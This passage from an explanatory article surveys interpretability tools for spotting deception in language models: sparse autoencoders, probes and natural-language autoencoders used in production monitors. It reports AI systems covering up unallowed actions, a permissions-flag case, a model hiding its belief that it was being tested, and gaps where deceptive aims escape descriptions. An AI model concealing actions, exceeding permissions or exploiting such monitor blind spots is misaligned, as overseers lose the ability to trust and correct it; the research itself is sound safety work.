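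This comparison may even make the ordinary probe look better than it is. The latents had helped the team notice that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before training the final probes. Without that step, the ordinary probe might have relied on the brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, reports that simpler methods could find such flaws about as well, and that adding SAE probes to a collection of other methods brought no consistent improvement.

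### From latents to written descriptions

The harmful-intent experiments and similar failures elsewhere led the Google DeepMind team to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that by December 2025 the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems whose solutions it could measure directly.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. It made the change partly out of urgency, because some AI systems are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down and have tried to cover up actions that were not allowed.

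Translating activations into text has proved more tractable, and Anthropic already uses such translations in its production monitors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which uses two copies of the language model. One copy, the *activation verbalizer*, describes an activation in text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction accurate. The method resembles an SAE, but with a passage of text in place of the list of latent values.

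A description in sentences could help with conjunctions because it can state directly that the belief and the aim concern the same claim, even when the combination is too rare to have its own latent. It also needs no separate label, unlike the output of older tools such as SAEs, which "don't speak for themselves", as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts it. This removes one of the main causes of confusion in the lying game.

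The training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. A deceptive aim that contributes little to the activation could be missing from the description for much the same reason that a weak concept gets no latent. The verbalizer can also invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training, and that AI agents equipped with them did better than baselines at investigating a model deliberately trained to have faults. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish how often a description would mention a lie.

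A comparison in the Mythos Preview card shows how hard these descriptions are to check. Anthropic used the verbalizer to judge whether the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and compared the judgements with a probe for the same belief. The two agreed only weakly. Anthropic considered the probe noisy, but without cases where the model's belief is known, it is hard to tell which tool was wrong more often. Lindsey's team does not yet consider its text-based tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

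Dictionaries remain in use alongside them. In the cover-up episodes, Anthropic compared active latents with the verbalizer's descriptions. Having both was useful in the case of the permissions flag, where the latents alone might have suggested a guiltier motive. Researchers are also still developing SAEs. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a version that works on averages over a whole turn of conversation, which might suit a lie that spans many sentences but could hide a brief one, as with Hoffend's averaging. The October *Circuits Updates* described a competing approach, the J++ lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model is using in its reasoning. Goodfire supplied the Llama dictionaries for the snail experiment, but Cammarata, who works there, now argues for studying a network's own neurons and circuits without training a second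 network to decompose them.
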